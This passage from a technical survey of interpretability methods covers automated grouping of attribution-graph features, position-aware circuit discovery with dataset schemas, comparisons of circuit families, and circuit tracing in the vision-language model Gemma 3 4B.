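Language models can already do some of the grouping. In *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*, GPT-5 mini describes each feature in a Gemma 2 2B graph from five text examples and the tokens the feature promotes or suppresses. It then proposes groups for the 50 most influential features, assigns the others in batches, and merges or removes groups. This costs about 5 cents for a graph with 40 to 80 features and about 60 cents for one with 585.

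The researchers compared the results with 15 graphs that people had annotated. Another language model was given the description of a group and had to pick the one feature out of ten that belonged to it. It succeeded 66.6% of the time for the human groups and 80.8% for automatic groups of similar size. In a test with text samples, the two kinds of group scored almost the same. However, groups score higher on these tests when their members have similar descriptions. A person may instead group features that play the same role in the graph but have different descriptions, which would lower the score. The automatic reader ignores edges, layers and token positions.

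On 100 two-step questions like the one about Dallas, the reader produced a group of features for the middle step in 97. In two of the other three, the features were in the graph but the reader missed them. Suppressing the groups it found made the right answer less likely, and doubling their activations made it more likely. Its labels were too coarse for arithmetic, which depends on distinctions such as "ends in 5" versus "about 92".

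A harder test is to look for something interesting without knowing what it will be. The researchers generated graphs for 1,000 Wikipedia snippets and had GPT-5.4 select ten for human review. Two of the ten were interesting. In one, Gemma continues "the highway begins to follow the North" with "Fork", and features for rivers are active although the text hasn't mentioned water. Gemma goes on to write "of the Flathead River", so it may have been planning ahead.

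*Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* groups features by how they respond to additional prompts that a language model writes. These responses give the reader more evidence about each feature than a handful of stored examples would. An accompanying forum post, *Automated Circuit Interpretation via Probe Prompting*, limits its claims to short factual prompts and excludes long reasoning and adversarial text. Both automatic methods start from the features in the graph, so they can make a large graph easier to read but can't recover the computation behind an error node or find a feature that another feature has suppressed.

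### How often the method works

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that the method gave "satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts we've tried". They say the share is hard to quantify precisely, and they don't give the number of prompts or define "satisfying insight". The prompts also weren't necessarily typical of what people ask Haiku, so the estimate doesn't show how often the method would work on a random sample of conversations.

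The published case studies come from the quarter of prompts where tracing succeeded. The researchers call them a biased sample and say they show that certain mechanisms exist, but not how common they are. They also say that even the successful graphs capture only a small fraction of what the model does. The one-quarter estimate dates from March 2025, before the work on attention that made the repeated-name prompt more informative, so tracing may succeed more often with current methods.

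## Text prompts of unequal length: matching positions across prompts

A researcher can draw an attribution graph without aligning token positions across prompts, but must align them to patch activations between prompts or to average scores position by position. Comparing or merging two graphs also requires deciding which nodes correspond, because each feature node belongs to one token position.

### How one extra token spoils a patch

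Take two invented prompts, "Mary and John ate. John gave a drink to" and "Siobhan and John ate. John gave a drink to". Suppose the tokenizer stores "Mary" as one token but splits "Siobhan" into two:

| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First prompt | Mary | and | John | ate | . | John | gave | a | drink | to | |
| Second prompt | Si | obhan | and | John | ate | . | John | gave | a | drink | to |

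Copying an MLP output at position 7 from the second prompt into the first replaces information about "gave" with information about "John". This may well change the answer, but it tests the effect of replacing a verb with a name, which reveals little about how the model keeps track of who should get the drink. The same problem occurs at the first prompt's last position, position 10, where the model gives its answer but the second prompt has "drink".

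Researchers usually avoid mismatched positions by writing counterfactual prompts of the same length. A common test is indirect-object identification, in which the model has to complete "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Haklay and colleagues pair this prompt with "When Dan and David went to the store, Sarah gave a drink to", which has the same structure and three unrelated names. In another of their tasks, the model has to complete "The war lasted from the year 1741 to the year 17" with a number above 41. The counterfactual prompt starts the war in 1701, so almost any ending is possible.

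*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) uses a copying task. The prompt contains five random words, a sixth word, ten more words, and then the first five again. The model should continue with the sixth word. Every word is a single token, and the counterfactual prompt replaces only the repeated five words with random ones. The two prompts are identical before the repetition, and no position can draw on later ones, so patching an earlier position changes nothing. The researchers' scores by position were exactly zero there, even though the model needs the first occurrence of the words to find the answer. The choice of counterfactual prompt therefore also limits the positions where patching can detect an effect.

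Some tasks have several reasonable counterfactual prompts. WinoBias, a test of gender bias, includes sentences such as "The doctor offered apples to the nurse because she had too many of them". Haklay and colleagues added "The pronoun she refers to the" and had the model complete the sentence. The right answer is "doctor", but Llama-3-8B gave the stereotyped answer in 64.8% of such prompts. A researcher could change the pronoun, swap the professions or do both, and each choice would isolate a different part of the process. Haklay and colleagues instead replaced activations with averages over 16 examples covering all the combinations.

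### What a single score per connection hides

Equal length within each pair is not enough for averaging over a dataset, because one pair may have 15 tokens and the next 18. Automatic methods commonly get around this by ignoring positions. They add up a connection's scores over the whole prompt and give it one total. The invented scores below show two ways in which this can go wrong:

| Connection | Position 3 | Position 7 | Position 10 | Total |
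|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | +0.6 | −0.6 | 0 | 0 |
| B | +0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| C | +0.2 | +0.2 | +0.2 | 0.6 |

Connection A has the largest effects in the table, but they have opposite signs and cancel to zero when summed across positions, so A ranks last. Connection C ranks first because its small effects at three positions add up to more than B's large effect at one.

Haklay and colleagues measured both problems in GPT-2 small on the indirect-object task. For the first, they ranked all connections twice, once letting opposite signs cancel within a prompt and once adding up absolute values. The two lists of the top 1% differed in 17.1% of their entries, while lists made with the same method on different subsets of the data differed in only 3.9%. A similar comparison for the second problem gave 17.5% against 3.6%. So about one in six of the highest-ranked connections depends on how the method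 combines positions.

A single score also means that a component is included at every position in the prompt or at none. If an attention head matters only at the last token, the circuit must still include it at every other position, which makes the circuit larger than necessary.

### Scoring each position separately

Haklay and colleagues propose position-aware edge attribution patching (PEAP), which scores each connection separately at each position. The standard estimate in attribution patching covers only connections within one position, so they extended it to attention, which connects different positions.

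When a head moves information from position $j$ to position $i$, a change can enter through the query vector at $i$, the key vector at $j$, or the value vector at $j$, which carries what the head moves. PEAP replaces one of these vectors with its counterpart from the counterfactual prompt and recalculates the head's output at $i$. For a key, with $d$ as the length of the key vectors, this gives

$$z^*_{i} = W_O \sum_m A^*_{im}\, v_m, \qquad A^*_{i} = \text{softmax}\!\left(\frac{q_i\,[k_1, \dots, k^*_j, \dots, k_i]^T}{\sqrt{d}}\right)$$

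PEAP then estimates the effect on the quantity of interest $M$, such as the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John":

$$\text{effect} \approx (z^*_i - z_i)^T\, \nabla_{z_i} M$$

The attention weights can change in this calculation, so PEAP includes the influence that an attribution graph leaves out by freezing them. However, it assigns that influence to whole heads and doesn't identify the features behind it.

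To build a circuit, the algorithm starts at the output and repeatedly adds the highest-scoring connection that leads into the circuit so far. Finally, it removes anything that has no path to the input tokens. The search is large because every position has its own copy of each component. On the indirect-object task, GPT-2 small has about 593,000 possible connections on average, and Llama-3-8B has about 25.7 million.

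In a first test, the researchers used 500 prompts about years to find circuits in GPT-2 small and another 500 to evaluate them. The position-aware circuits were about as faithful as circuits without positions and had orders of magnitude fewer connections. Part of this reduction comes from the design, since a position-aware circuit doesn't have to repeat every connection at every position.

### Dataset schemas

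The prompts about years all come from one template and have the same number of tokens, which makes averaging easy. In earlier work on the indirect-object task, the prompts varied in wording, but researchers could still match them using five single-token roles, identified by hand, that occur in every prompt: the indirect object, the first and second mentions of the subject, the token after the first mention, and the final token.

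Haklay and colleagues extend this idea to whole prompts. A dataset schema is a list of named spans that appear in the same order in every prompt and together cover all its tokens. One possible schema for the two invented prompts is:

| Span | First prompt | Second prompt |
|---|---|---|
| First name | Mary | Si, obhan |
| Link | and | and |
| Second name | John | John |
| Event | ate . | ate . |
| Repeated name | John | John |
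| Action | gave a drink | gave a drink |
| Final word | to | to |

"Gave" is at position 7 in one prompt and position 8 in the other, but it belongs to the "Action" span in both. The researchers can now average scores by span:

$$g_S(e) = \frac{1}{|D|} \sum_{x \in D}\; \sum_{e' \in f_x(e)} g_x(e')$$

Here $D$ is the dataset and $e$ is a connection between two components at particular spans. The set $f_x(e)$ contains the matching connections between individual tokens of prompt $x$, and $g_x$ is their PEAP score. In the second prompt, a connection from "First name" to "Final word" combines the scores of the token-level connections that start at "Si" and at "obhan". To test the finished circuit on a prompt, the researchers convert spans back to tokens, keeping every token-level connection that belongs to the chosen spans.

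With this formula, scores of opposite sign can still cancel inside a span, so a schema with a few long spans has much the same problem as a method without positions. The schema also applies only after PEAP has scored each prompt, so it doesn't make the Mary and Siobhan prompts a valid pair for patching. "Siobhan" would still need a counterfactual name with two tokens.

### Generating and checking a schema

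Writing a schema by hand requires knowledge of both the task and the model, so Haklay and colleagues had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write one. Claude received three groups of five example prompts, proposed a schema for each group, and merged the three into one. It then tried to apply the merged schema to all 15 examples and started again if it failed on 20% or more of them. Once a schema passed, Claude divided every prompt in the dataset into spans. Llama-3-70B and GPT-4o didn't do this reliably enough.

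A schema based only on the text may miss distinctions that affect the answer of the model under study. In a second version, the researchers also told Claude which tokens had an unusually large influence on that answer, according to the gradient of $M$ with respect to each token's embedding. On the prompts about years, Claude had put all four digits of the starting year in one span, but with this information it separated the first two digits from the last two, as the human schema did. The last two digits should have their own span because they set the number the answer must exceed.

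A program checked whether each division was valid, meaning that every token belonged to exactly one span and the spans were in the right order. The main results used the best of three runs for each setting. In those runs, 92.4% to 100% of divisions were valid, and Claude's agreement with a person who applied the same schemas by hand ranged from 81.5% to 100%. Across all runs, validity fell as low as 48.1%, so a single attempt may not be enough.

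The researchers compared circuits on three tasks:

| Task | Models | What the model has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Indirect object | GPT-2 small, Llama-3-8B | Name the person who receives something |
| Years | GPT-2 small | Give an end year later than the start year |
| WinoBias | Llama-3-8B | Say which profession a pronoun refers to |

Llama-3-8B is missing from the second task because of its tokenizer, which splits a four-digit year into three digits and one digit. The prompt ends after two digits, a split the model has presumably not seen in training, and the model got none of the answers right.

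The main measure was how often a circuit's most likely next token matched the full model's. On every task, position-aware circuits reached a high score at much smaller sizes than circuits that ignored position. Claude wrote better schemas when given information about which tokens were influential, and the resulting circuits were about as faithful as those from human schemas.

On WinoBias, small circuits often gave the correct answer, even though the researchers had kept only prompts on which Llama gives the stereotyped one. As the circuits grew, they became biased like the full model. This pattern was stronger in the position-aware circuits. Some components may push towards the correct answer and others towards the stereotyped one, so a small circuit may contain an unrepresentative selection of them.

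All of this assumes that the prompts share a sequence of roles, but the order can differ even within the indirect-object task. In "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the indirect object (A) comes before the subject (B), so the order of names, including the answer, is ABBA. If the sentence starts "When John and Mary", the order is BABA. Haklay and colleagues had to treat these as two datasets with two schemas. A single schema could cover both only by putting the first two names in one span, which would mix the signals from the giver and the recipient. Ordinary conversations vary far more, and many probably share no useful schema.

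In principle, the same way of matching positions could help merge attribution graphs. A researcher could add up the edge weights between two features over matching spans, then average the totals across prompts. This would work only for prompts that fit one schema, so it would suit a family of questions about state capitals better than a general map of the model.

### Families of circuits for one task

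Averaging over prompts also assumes that the model handles them in a similar way. Franco, Tassis and colleagues (2026) tested this on the indirect-object task in *Finding Highly Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*. They used 3,000 prompts, with 100 examples for each of 15 wordings in each of two name orders, and traced a separate circuit for every prompt that the model answered correctly.

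Their method, ACC++, needs only one run of the model, without a counterfactual prompt or trained dictionary. It starts with the components that directly affect the answer's logit. For each attention head among them, it splits the head's query-key matrix into pairs of directions and calculates how much every earlier component contributes along each direction. It then removes the strongest contributions until the head's attention weight falls below a threshold. The removed contributions become connections in the circuit, and the search continues backwards from the components that wrote them. The ranking of contributions accounts for competition between positions in the softmax, unlike a list of raw attention scores.

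The researchers then grouped prompts whose circuits shared many parts. The groups were clearest when they compared not only which components were connected but also the direction through which each connection passed. No model had a single circuit for the task:

- In GPT-2 small, the circuits split mainly by name order, with one family for ABBA prompts and one for BABA prompts.
- In Pythia-160M, a model of similar size and design, they grouped mainly by wording.
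- In Gemma 2 2B, there was only a weak split by name order. Circuits for the same template were hardly more alike than circuits for prompts chosen from the whole dataset.

Franco and colleagues suggest studying one representative circuit from each family, the one most similar on average to the others. This is more manageable than studying 3,000 separate circuits, and it avoids using an average circuit that may not match any prompt. It works less well for Gemma, whose circuits seem to depend on details other than name order and wording.

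These results also affect the choice of schema, because two prompts can have perfectly matched roles and still have different circuits. In GPT-2 small, treating ABBA and BABA prompts as separate datasets happens to follow the boundary between the two families. In Pythia-160M, a schema for all ABBA prompts would average over many wordings that the model seems to handle through different connections.

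### Whether different circuits mean different mechanisms

Bayat Makou and colleagues designed their copying task to answer this question. They sorted words into four groups by how often they occur in the training text and added a fifth condition with words from all groups. The task is the same in each condition, so there is no obvious reason for a model to solve it differently. They found the circuits with ACDC, an automatic search that removes a connection if replacing its activation with the counterfactual one hardly changes the output. Three runs per condition in each of five Pythia models, from 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, produced 75 circuits.

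Circuits from different conditions overlapped slightly less than repeated circuits from the same condition, and the difference was statistically reliable in every model. Based on structure alone, the models seemed to have partly separate circuits for rare and common words.

To test what the differences do, the researchers then took the connections found in all five conditions, added those found only for one condition, and measured the gain in accuracy on every condition. The added connections improved accuracy on the other conditions almost as much as on their own. In the four larger models, connections found in at least three of the five conditions were enough for nearly all of the circuits' accuracy. Bayat Makou and colleagues call this "phantom specialization".

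A test that never finds real differences would give the same result, so the researchers also trained six small models that do use two mechanisms. One cue at the start of the prompt tells the model to copy from the text, and another tells it to answer from a memorised table. Before searching for circuits, the researchers confirmed that copying depended on attention heads and the memorised answers on MLP layers. In the comparison below, overlap is the number of shared connections divided by the number found in either circuit, and transfer is the gain on other conditions as a share of the gain on a circuit's own condition:

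| | Word frequency | Two known mechanisms |
|---|---|---|
| Overlap between repeated runs | 0.39–0.80 | 0.79 |
| Overlap between conditions | 0.37–0.76 | 0.21 |
| Transfer to other conditions | 81–97% | about −6% |

In small models built to have two different mechanisms, overlap fell sharply, and the connections specific to one condition gave no benefit on the other. The tests can therefore detect a clear difference, at least in models like these.

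In the frequency experiment, the specific connections still gave an extra 1.6 to 2.9 percentage points on their own condition. That advantage disappeared when the researchers set removed activations to zero instead of taking them from the counterfactual prompt. They conclude that the advantage came from the intervention. This is plausible but uncertain, because setting activations to zero also reduced the larger models' accuracy to near chance, which left little room for an advantage to appear.

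Much of the difference between circuits comes from the search itself. In the largest model, only 21% to 27% of connections appeared in all three runs on the same condition. Even so, circuits were about as accurate on another run's test data as on their own. If a model has several interchangeable routes, small changes in the data can determine which ones the search keeps. Bayat Makou and colleagues recommend at least three runs and keeping only the connections that most of them find. Repeating runs adds to the compute needed, which was about 736 GPU-hours for their 75 circuits.

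They also repeated the main tests on subject-verb agreement. The circuits again differed but transferred well, although in one model, Pythia-410M, they kept a small but statistically significant advantage on their own condition.

### Where position could still hide a difference

ACDC decides whether to keep each connection once for the whole prompt. If a model used the same connection at one position for rare words and at another for common words, the circuits for both would include it at both positions. Transfer could then seem better than it is.

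Bayat Makou and colleagues checked for this by scoring each of the five positions where their prompts and counterfactual prompts differ separately. Summing over positions cancelled 7% to 13% of the total score. Most of the remaining score, 64% to 74%, was at the last position, where the model gives its answer. For connections that two circuits shared, they compared how the scores were spread over the five positions. The average cosine similarity was 0.981 to 0.995 for circuits from the same condition and 0.978 to 0.990 for circuits from different conditions.

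This small difference was statistically significant in all five models. The researchers didn't repeat the circuit search with separate decisions at each position, so they can't tell whether it affects the answer. The copying task is also an easy case, because every prompt has the same length and layout. When prompts vary more, ignoring positions could hide much more.

One practical advantage of a circuit without positions is that it can run on prompts of any length. In Pythia-160M, the researchers made short prompts by removing the ten words between the two occurrences of the phrase. A circuit found on the long prompts was right on 92.4% of long prompts and 88.9% of short ones. A circuit found on the short prompts was right on 82.7% of short prompts and 80.4% of long ones. A position-aware circuit would need a schema for this comparison.

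The circuit families for the indirect-object task follow name order or wording, so they are unlikely to be random noise from the tracing method. But they may not be separate mechanisms, since the circuits for rare and common words also differed systematically without any clear difference in what they did. Bayat Makou and colleagues point out that Franco and colleagues didn't test whether a circuit from one family still produces the right name on prompts from another. If the ABBA circuit failed on BABA prompts, GPT-2 small would probably have two mechanisms. If it worked, the families might be interchangeable ways of producing the same result.

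Shared components can also be misleading. The ACC++ traces show that one attention head can play the same general role under two templates while responding to different signals, a difference that counting shared heads would not reveal.

### Matching features by what they respond to

Researchers can also compare two prompts without matching positions, by comparing the lists of active features in their attribution graphs, as in the search for "can't answer" features. Both graphs must use the same dictionary, and the comparison finds only exact matches. "Say Austin" and "say Sacramento" are different features, although they have the same role in their two graphs. Lindsey and colleagues matched such features by hand when they compared the Dallas and Oakland prompts.

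*Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* tries to make this matching systematic. It measures each feature's activity on short additional prompts and records which word activates the feature most, how concentrated its activity is, and whether the pattern holds across prompts. A feature that is consistently most active on "Texas" gets the label "Texas". If a feature peaks on a function word such as "is", the method looks for a nearby content word and may label the feature "say Austin". Because labels depend on a feature's relation to words, the same label can apply at position 7 in one prompt and position 12 in another.

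In tests that swapped one entity for another in otherwise similar prompts, about 64% of features carried over. Overlap was around 80% to 92% in early layers and between zero and 50% in late ones. We would expect this if early features respond to the shared wording and late features promote the particular answer. Matching by role is therefore most necessary in late layers, because the features themselves differ.

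The prompts in these tests had the same structure, so the results don't show that the method works with paraphrases or a different word order. The method also depends on suitable additional prompts. When its developer used English prompts to analyse the French sentence "le contraire de 'petit' est", the method found no valid groups. Results improved after the developer added French prompts and function words and corrected some of the output by hand.

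## A picture and a caption: tracing one image prompt

Gemma 3 4B is a small open vision-language model (VLM) from Google. Given a photograph of a sea otter and the words "This is the image of a", it continues with the tokens "sea" and "otter". *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (February 2026) includes this prompt among its examples, with one graph for each token. The researchers first traced "sea", which the model predicted with a probability above 90%, then added "sea" to the prompt and traced "otter".

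The model's vision encoder, SigLIP, turns the picture into vectors, and its 34-layer language model processes those vectors together with the text. The attribution graph covers only the language model.

### Where the graph starts

SigLIP divides an image of 896 by 896 pixels into a 64 by 64 grid of patches, each 14 by 14 pixels, and passes the 4,096 patches through its own transformer layers. The model then pools the results into 256 vectors, one for every 16 patches. These vectors are the image tokens, and each takes up one token position in the language model, as a word would.

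An image token therefore gets an embedding node in the graph, and its edges are computed with the same formula as for text. But the node is much less informative, because a path traced back to it ends at a vector that a deep network has already computed, rather than at a readable word like "Digital" in the acronym prompt. If SigLIP has recognised the otter, the graph can show that this information reached the language model, but not how SigLIP obtained it. The replacement score doesn't reflect this gap, because it counts every path that starts at a prompt token as explained.

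An image token also doesn't necessarily represent its own part of the picture, because attention inside SigLIP has already mixed information from different patches. The language model mixes this information further. A text token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens, but an image token in Gemma 3 can attend to every other image token. For 256 image tokens, this raises the number of possible attention pairs from 32,896 to 65,536, including each token paired with itself.

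The researchers adapted the graph so that edges can also run from later image positions to earlier ones. This creates no loops, because every edge still leads from a lower layer to a higher one. But it makes position a poor guide to content, since information about the otter's head may end up at a position that covers water. Because attention patterns are frozen, the graph also doesn't explain why one part of the picture attended to another.

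### Transcoders for pictures and text

The researchers trained a PLT for each of the 34 layers. Each has 163,840 features, 64 times the width of the residual stream, and keeps the 48 most active ones at each token position. The training data came from three sources:

- 144,000 passages of ordinary text, each 2,048 tokens long
- 144,000 captioned pictures from ImageNet, a standard image collection
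- 72,000 pictures with questions and answers from a collection called Cauldron

This mixture was still mostly text. The passages contain about 295 million tokens, and the 216,000 pictures, at 256 tokens each, add about 55 million. Training took around 60 hours on eight H100s.

Transcoders trained only on text left a larger share of the variance in MLP outputs unexplained in every layer. The gap was widest in the middle layers, where the researchers believe the model combines visual information with meaning. However, they measured each set on the kind of data it was trained on. Image tokens may be easier to reconstruct than text, which would produce a gap even if training on pictures taught the transcoders nothing useful. Scoring both sets on the same pictures would settle this.

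Many features in the early layers were rarely active. The researchers suggest that the vectors from SigLIP may pack many concepts together and need a larger dictionary to separate them. They also had no reliable way to identify early features for colours, patterns and other simple visual properties. These problems make the part of the graph closest to the picture the hardest to read. Layer 11, one of the layers that can attend to the whole sequence instead of only nearby tokens, was also difficult because its features seem to mix information from everywhere.

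### Working out what an image feature responds to

A researcher can label a text feature by reading the words on which it is most active. For an image feature, the equivalent record contains only a position, such as the 137th token of a certain picture. The researchers computed attention maps from SigLIP to find out what such a token might represent.

They took the last few layers of the encoder and selected the attention heads with the most concentrated attention. For each layer, they averaged the patterns of these heads into one matrix $\bar{A}$ and combined it with the identity matrix $I$, which stands for what each position keeps of its own vector:

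$$\tilde{A} = \tfrac{1}{2}(\bar{A} + I)$$

Multiplying these matrices across layers estimates how much each position drew from every other position. Suppose that patch P gives 80% of its attention to patch Q in the last layer, and Q gives 60% of its attention to patch S in the layer below. The formula halves these weights to 0.4 and 0.3, so the route from S through Q to P has a weight of 0.12. The researchers summed the weights of all such routes and laid the totals over the picture as a heat map.

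These maps are a weak basis for labelling features. Each map belongs to an image token, so all 48 features active at that token in a given layer share the same map, whatever they represent. The maps also stop at the end of SigLIP, so they omit the mixing among image tokens in the language model. The researchers report that the maps sometimes miss the relevant region.

Pictures also supply fewer useful examples than text. A few hundred tokens of text can give hundreds of different contexts for a feature, but many of a picture's 256 tokens may show the same fur or water. In a bad case, the whole picture is no more informative than one word. Computing a graph for a simple question about an image took about 20 minutes on one H100, but collecting examples for the roughly 1,000 features in a graph took about 20 hours. At that rate, labelling 24 graphs takes as much computing time as training all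 the transcoders.

The main collection of examples had 28,000 pictures, plus text. For the otter graph, the researchers added 30 pictures of sea otters, which made the features much easier to interpret. They still needed the main collection, because pictures of otters alone can't show whether a feature also responds to dogs.

### An otter, a sum and a sixth finger

*Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* describes several kinds of association in the otter graph. One feature responds to pictures of sea urchins, sea slugs and sea cucumbers, which look different but share the word "sea" in their names. Another represents the Pacific coast from California to Japan, where sea otters live. A third represents sea lions and is strongly active even though the picture shows none.

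The researchers think the sea lion feature was active because the animals look similar, and see this as a hint that the language model has a purely visual space of concepts. The feature was active before "sea" appeared in the prompt, so reading the word can't have triggered it. But Gemma was about to say "sea", so the word's presence in "sea lion" could still explain the activation. Other features in high layers respond to sea otters, seals and beavers. The animals' names don't explain this grouping, but all three are furry and live in water, and the features could represent that as easily as a shared appearance.

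To study arithmetic, the researchers used a picture of an unfinished sum, 1 + 2. Low layers had features for numerals, including one for numbers from 0 to 5. Middle layers had visual features for "3", the answer. Elsewhere they found features for groups of three objects and for the area around 3 on the axis of a chart. They conclude that Gemma does part of the calculation with visual features. In the supplement, however, they suggest that a group of features for mathematical operations, in the middle and upper layers, does the addition semantically.

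The graph doesn't show which of these accounts is right. The researchers acknowledge that they could hardly tell features that carry out a calculation from those that represent its result. For the prompt "calc: 36+59=", running all 10,000 sums gave an exact description of each feature. A similar test here would use pictures of many sums and check which features respond to the operands and which to the answer.

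In the third example, Gemma makes an error. It is shown a hand with six fingers and asked to complete "The number of fingers in the image is", and it answers 5. The logit for 6 is no higher than the logits for unrelated digits such as 7 or 1. In the graph, image tokens activate a visual feature that represents a hand together with the number five, and this feature promotes the answer 5. The researchers found no feature for six or for six objects, but they found features for the number 2 in the upper layers, possibly because hands come in pairs.

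This graph gives a plausible reason for the answer 5, namely that Gemma associates hands with five instead of counting. It doesn't explain why the sixth finger had no effect. SigLIP may not have passed on the number of fingers, or the language model may have received it and not used it. The researchers think the encoder is more likely at fault, because features for groups of three show that some counts do get through. But the absence of a "six" feature is weak evidence for this, because the dictionary may not contain one, or other features may have suppressed it, as happened to the "can't answer" features on the Michael Jordan prompt. A picture of six pencils would be a useful control. If a "six" feature appeared in that graph, it would show that the dictionary contains one and that SigLIP can pass on a count of six.

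Another way to look past the boundary is to train a probe, a simple classifier that predicts a fact from the activations. *Signals Are Present, Predictions Fail* (2026) does this for diagrams made of nodes and edges in Qwen3-VL 8B, an open VLM about twice the size of Gemma 3 4B. It measures the probes' accuracy layer by layer, both in the vision encoder and at the image positions of the language model. A similar probe for the number of fingers could show whether the count reached the language model, but not whether the model used it. To test whether models use the information in the diagrams, the study also intervenes on the activations, in both Qwen3-VL and Gemma 3 4B. The models already answered close to chance on some properties, so the intervention could reveal little about those.

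### From Mars to Earth

Given a picture of Mars and the text "This is the planet", Gemma answers "Mars". The graph for this prompt is one of the clearest in the study. An early visual feature for planets leads to more specific ones, which lead to a feature that responds to both the word "Mars" and pictures of the planet. This feature contributes most to the answer. Across the examples, the researchers found features that combine a visual concept with its meaning only from around layer 20. The addition example may be an exception, because the model seems to combine the numerals with their meaning earlier.

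Planet features in the lower and middle layers also activated features for rockets and space shuttles, although the picture contains neither. The researchers describe this as a visual association of ideas that is independent of meaning. This claim is hard to establish from the graph, because the language model has also learned from text in which planets and spacecraft appear together. The shuttle features may also not affect the answer, which researchers could test by suppressing them.

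The researchers tested the main path by circuit patching. They traced the same text with a picture of Earth and noted which visual features were active. Then, on the Mars prompt, they suppressed the middle-layer visual features for Mars and activated those for Earth. Later features and the output became related to Earth.

This swap resembles the experiment that swapped Texas for California in Claude 3.5 Haiku, but it is weaker evidence because the Gemma experiments ran on the replacement model, while the Haiku researchers changed the original model. The swap shows that the Earth features can lead to an Earth-related answer through later transcoder features, but Gemma's own MLP layers might respond differently.

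The researchers also judged the results qualitatively, so we don't know how often such swaps succeed or how strong they have to be. They grouped and labelled the features by hand, which they acknowledge made quantitative evaluation difficult. A better test would run the swap in Gemma itself on many pairs of pictures and compare the results with swaps of randomly chosen features.

All the examples come from one small Gemma 3 model, and the researchers suspect that SigLIP and two-way attention make it unusually complicated to trace. They often saw many nearly identical visual features in the same graph. A CLT might replace some of them with a single feature, but it could also skip steps that the model actually takes.

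### Grounding and hallucination in the same model

In May 2026, Damianos, Voukoutis and colleagues (2026), in *Transcoders Trace Visual Grounding and Hallucinations in Vision-Language Models*, studied Gemma 3 4B with smaller dictionaries and more measurements:

| | *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* | Damianos and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Features per layer | 163,840 | 40,960 |
| Active features per token position | 48 | 64 |
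| Training data | 360,000 text passages and pictures with text | 200 million tokens of text, then 300 million of pictures with text |
| Training time | About 60 hours on eight H100s | About 7 hours per layer on one A100, an older chip |
| Main evidence | Circuits labelled by hand, with some interventions | Removing parts of pictures; statistics of graphs |

Damianos and colleagues asked whether transcoders are better than SAEs at finding the parts of a picture that led a model to produce a given word in its caption. They trained both to reproduce the same MLP outputs, with 4.9% of the variance left unexplained by the transcoders and 4.8% by the SAEs. To score each image patch, they multiplied each feature's activation $f_i$ by the effect of its direction $d_i$ on the word's logit and summed over all features and layers. They then removed the ten highest-scoring patches and measured how much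 the word's probability fell.

In the paper's examples, removing the transcoder's patches lowered the probability more, and those patches matched the word better. The paper describes the effects as stronger and more stable, but supports this with individual pictures instead of averages over a dataset.

The scores themselves raise another problem. With $g$ as the gradient of the word's logit with respect to a layer's MLP output, the sum for one patch and layer is

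$$\sum_i f_i\,(d_i \cdot g) = \Big(\sum_i f_i\, d_i\Big) \cdot g$$

The expression in brackets is the reconstructed MLP output without its bias, so the sum does not depend on how each dictionary divides that output into features. Both dictionaries reconstruct the MLP output to within about 5%. If they use the same gradients, their scores should therefore differ only because of biases and reconstruction errors. A difference between the selected patches may be real, but it is little evidence that transcoders describe the model's steps more faithfully.

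As a control, the researchers paired pictures with questions that don't depend on them, such as "What is 20 + 30?" Removing the highest-scoring patches had almost no effect on the answer, and the graphs had very few connections from image tokens to the output. The small number of connections is more informative about the transcoders, because removing any patches should have little effect when Gemma doesn't need the picture.

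The study also tested whether the shape of a graph can reveal a hallucination, here an answer the picture doesn't support. It used 150 of Gemma's answers. GPT-5 had labelled 100 of them as hallucinated and 50 as correct. The researchers described each graph by five numbers, including the average length of its paths and the distance between the token positions they connect. The graphs for hallucinated answers had slightly shorter distances (64.5 positions against 69.6) and relied a little more on their single most active feature.

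A simple classifier using these five numbers reached an AUC of 0.68, meaning it would rank a randomly chosen hallucinated answer above a randomly chosen correct one 68% of the time. Guessing should give 50%, but the study's random baseline reached 55%, which suggests how much chance can affect a sample this small. Distances between positions also depend on the length of the prompt and the answer, so part of the signal may reflect those lengths rather than how Gemma used the picture. Damianos and colleagues call the result preliminary and don't claim that the classifier competes with detectors that analyse the answer itself.

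They also examined how specific their features are. On 10,000 captioned pictures, only 4 of the 40,960 features in a layer were active on just one vocabulary token, and about half were active on 21 to 100 different tokens. Requiring a single token is a very strict test of whether a feature has a single meaning, since a good feature for dogs should respond to "dog", "dogs" and "puppy". The 45 features that were active on all 2,413 tokens in the sample are a clearer problem, because they can't identify anything in particular.

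### Circuits inside the vision encoder

Extending the otter graph back to the pixels would require transcoders for SigLIP. Work on similar encoders suggests that this is possible but hard. Chatzoudis, Polyzos and colleagues (2026), in *Can Cross-Layer Transcoders Replace Vision Transformer Activations?*, trained CLTs for CLIP, an encoder that matches pictures with text. CLIP has an extra token that collects a summary of the picture, and it classifies the picture by comparing this summary with the names of the possible classes. The researchers replaced MLP layers with the CLT and measured the accuracy on 100 classes of ImageNet:

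| What the CLT replaced | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 80.4% |
| All 12 MLP layers, at the summary token only | 80.9% |
| The last five MLP layers, at all tokens | 80.4% |
| All 12 MLP layers, at all tokens | 68.9% |

The replacement works well for the summary token but loses accuracy when it covers the patches in every layer. The patches matter more for a VLM like Gemma because they supply the image tokens. A set of PLTs had the same weakness, at 70.1%. Chatzoudis and colleagues also traced contributions only between layers, not between features, and left attention for future work.

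*Metonymic Circuits for Abstract Concept Grounding in Vision Transformers* (Ding, Ma and colleagues, October 2026) traced circuits of features in CLIP and another encoder, DINOv2, to study how an encoder recognises an abstract idea such as "angry" in an icon. In these circuits, features for colours and simple shapes led to features for objects such as fire or a face, which supported "angry". When the icon contained written words, CLIP instead used a path from shapes to features for text.

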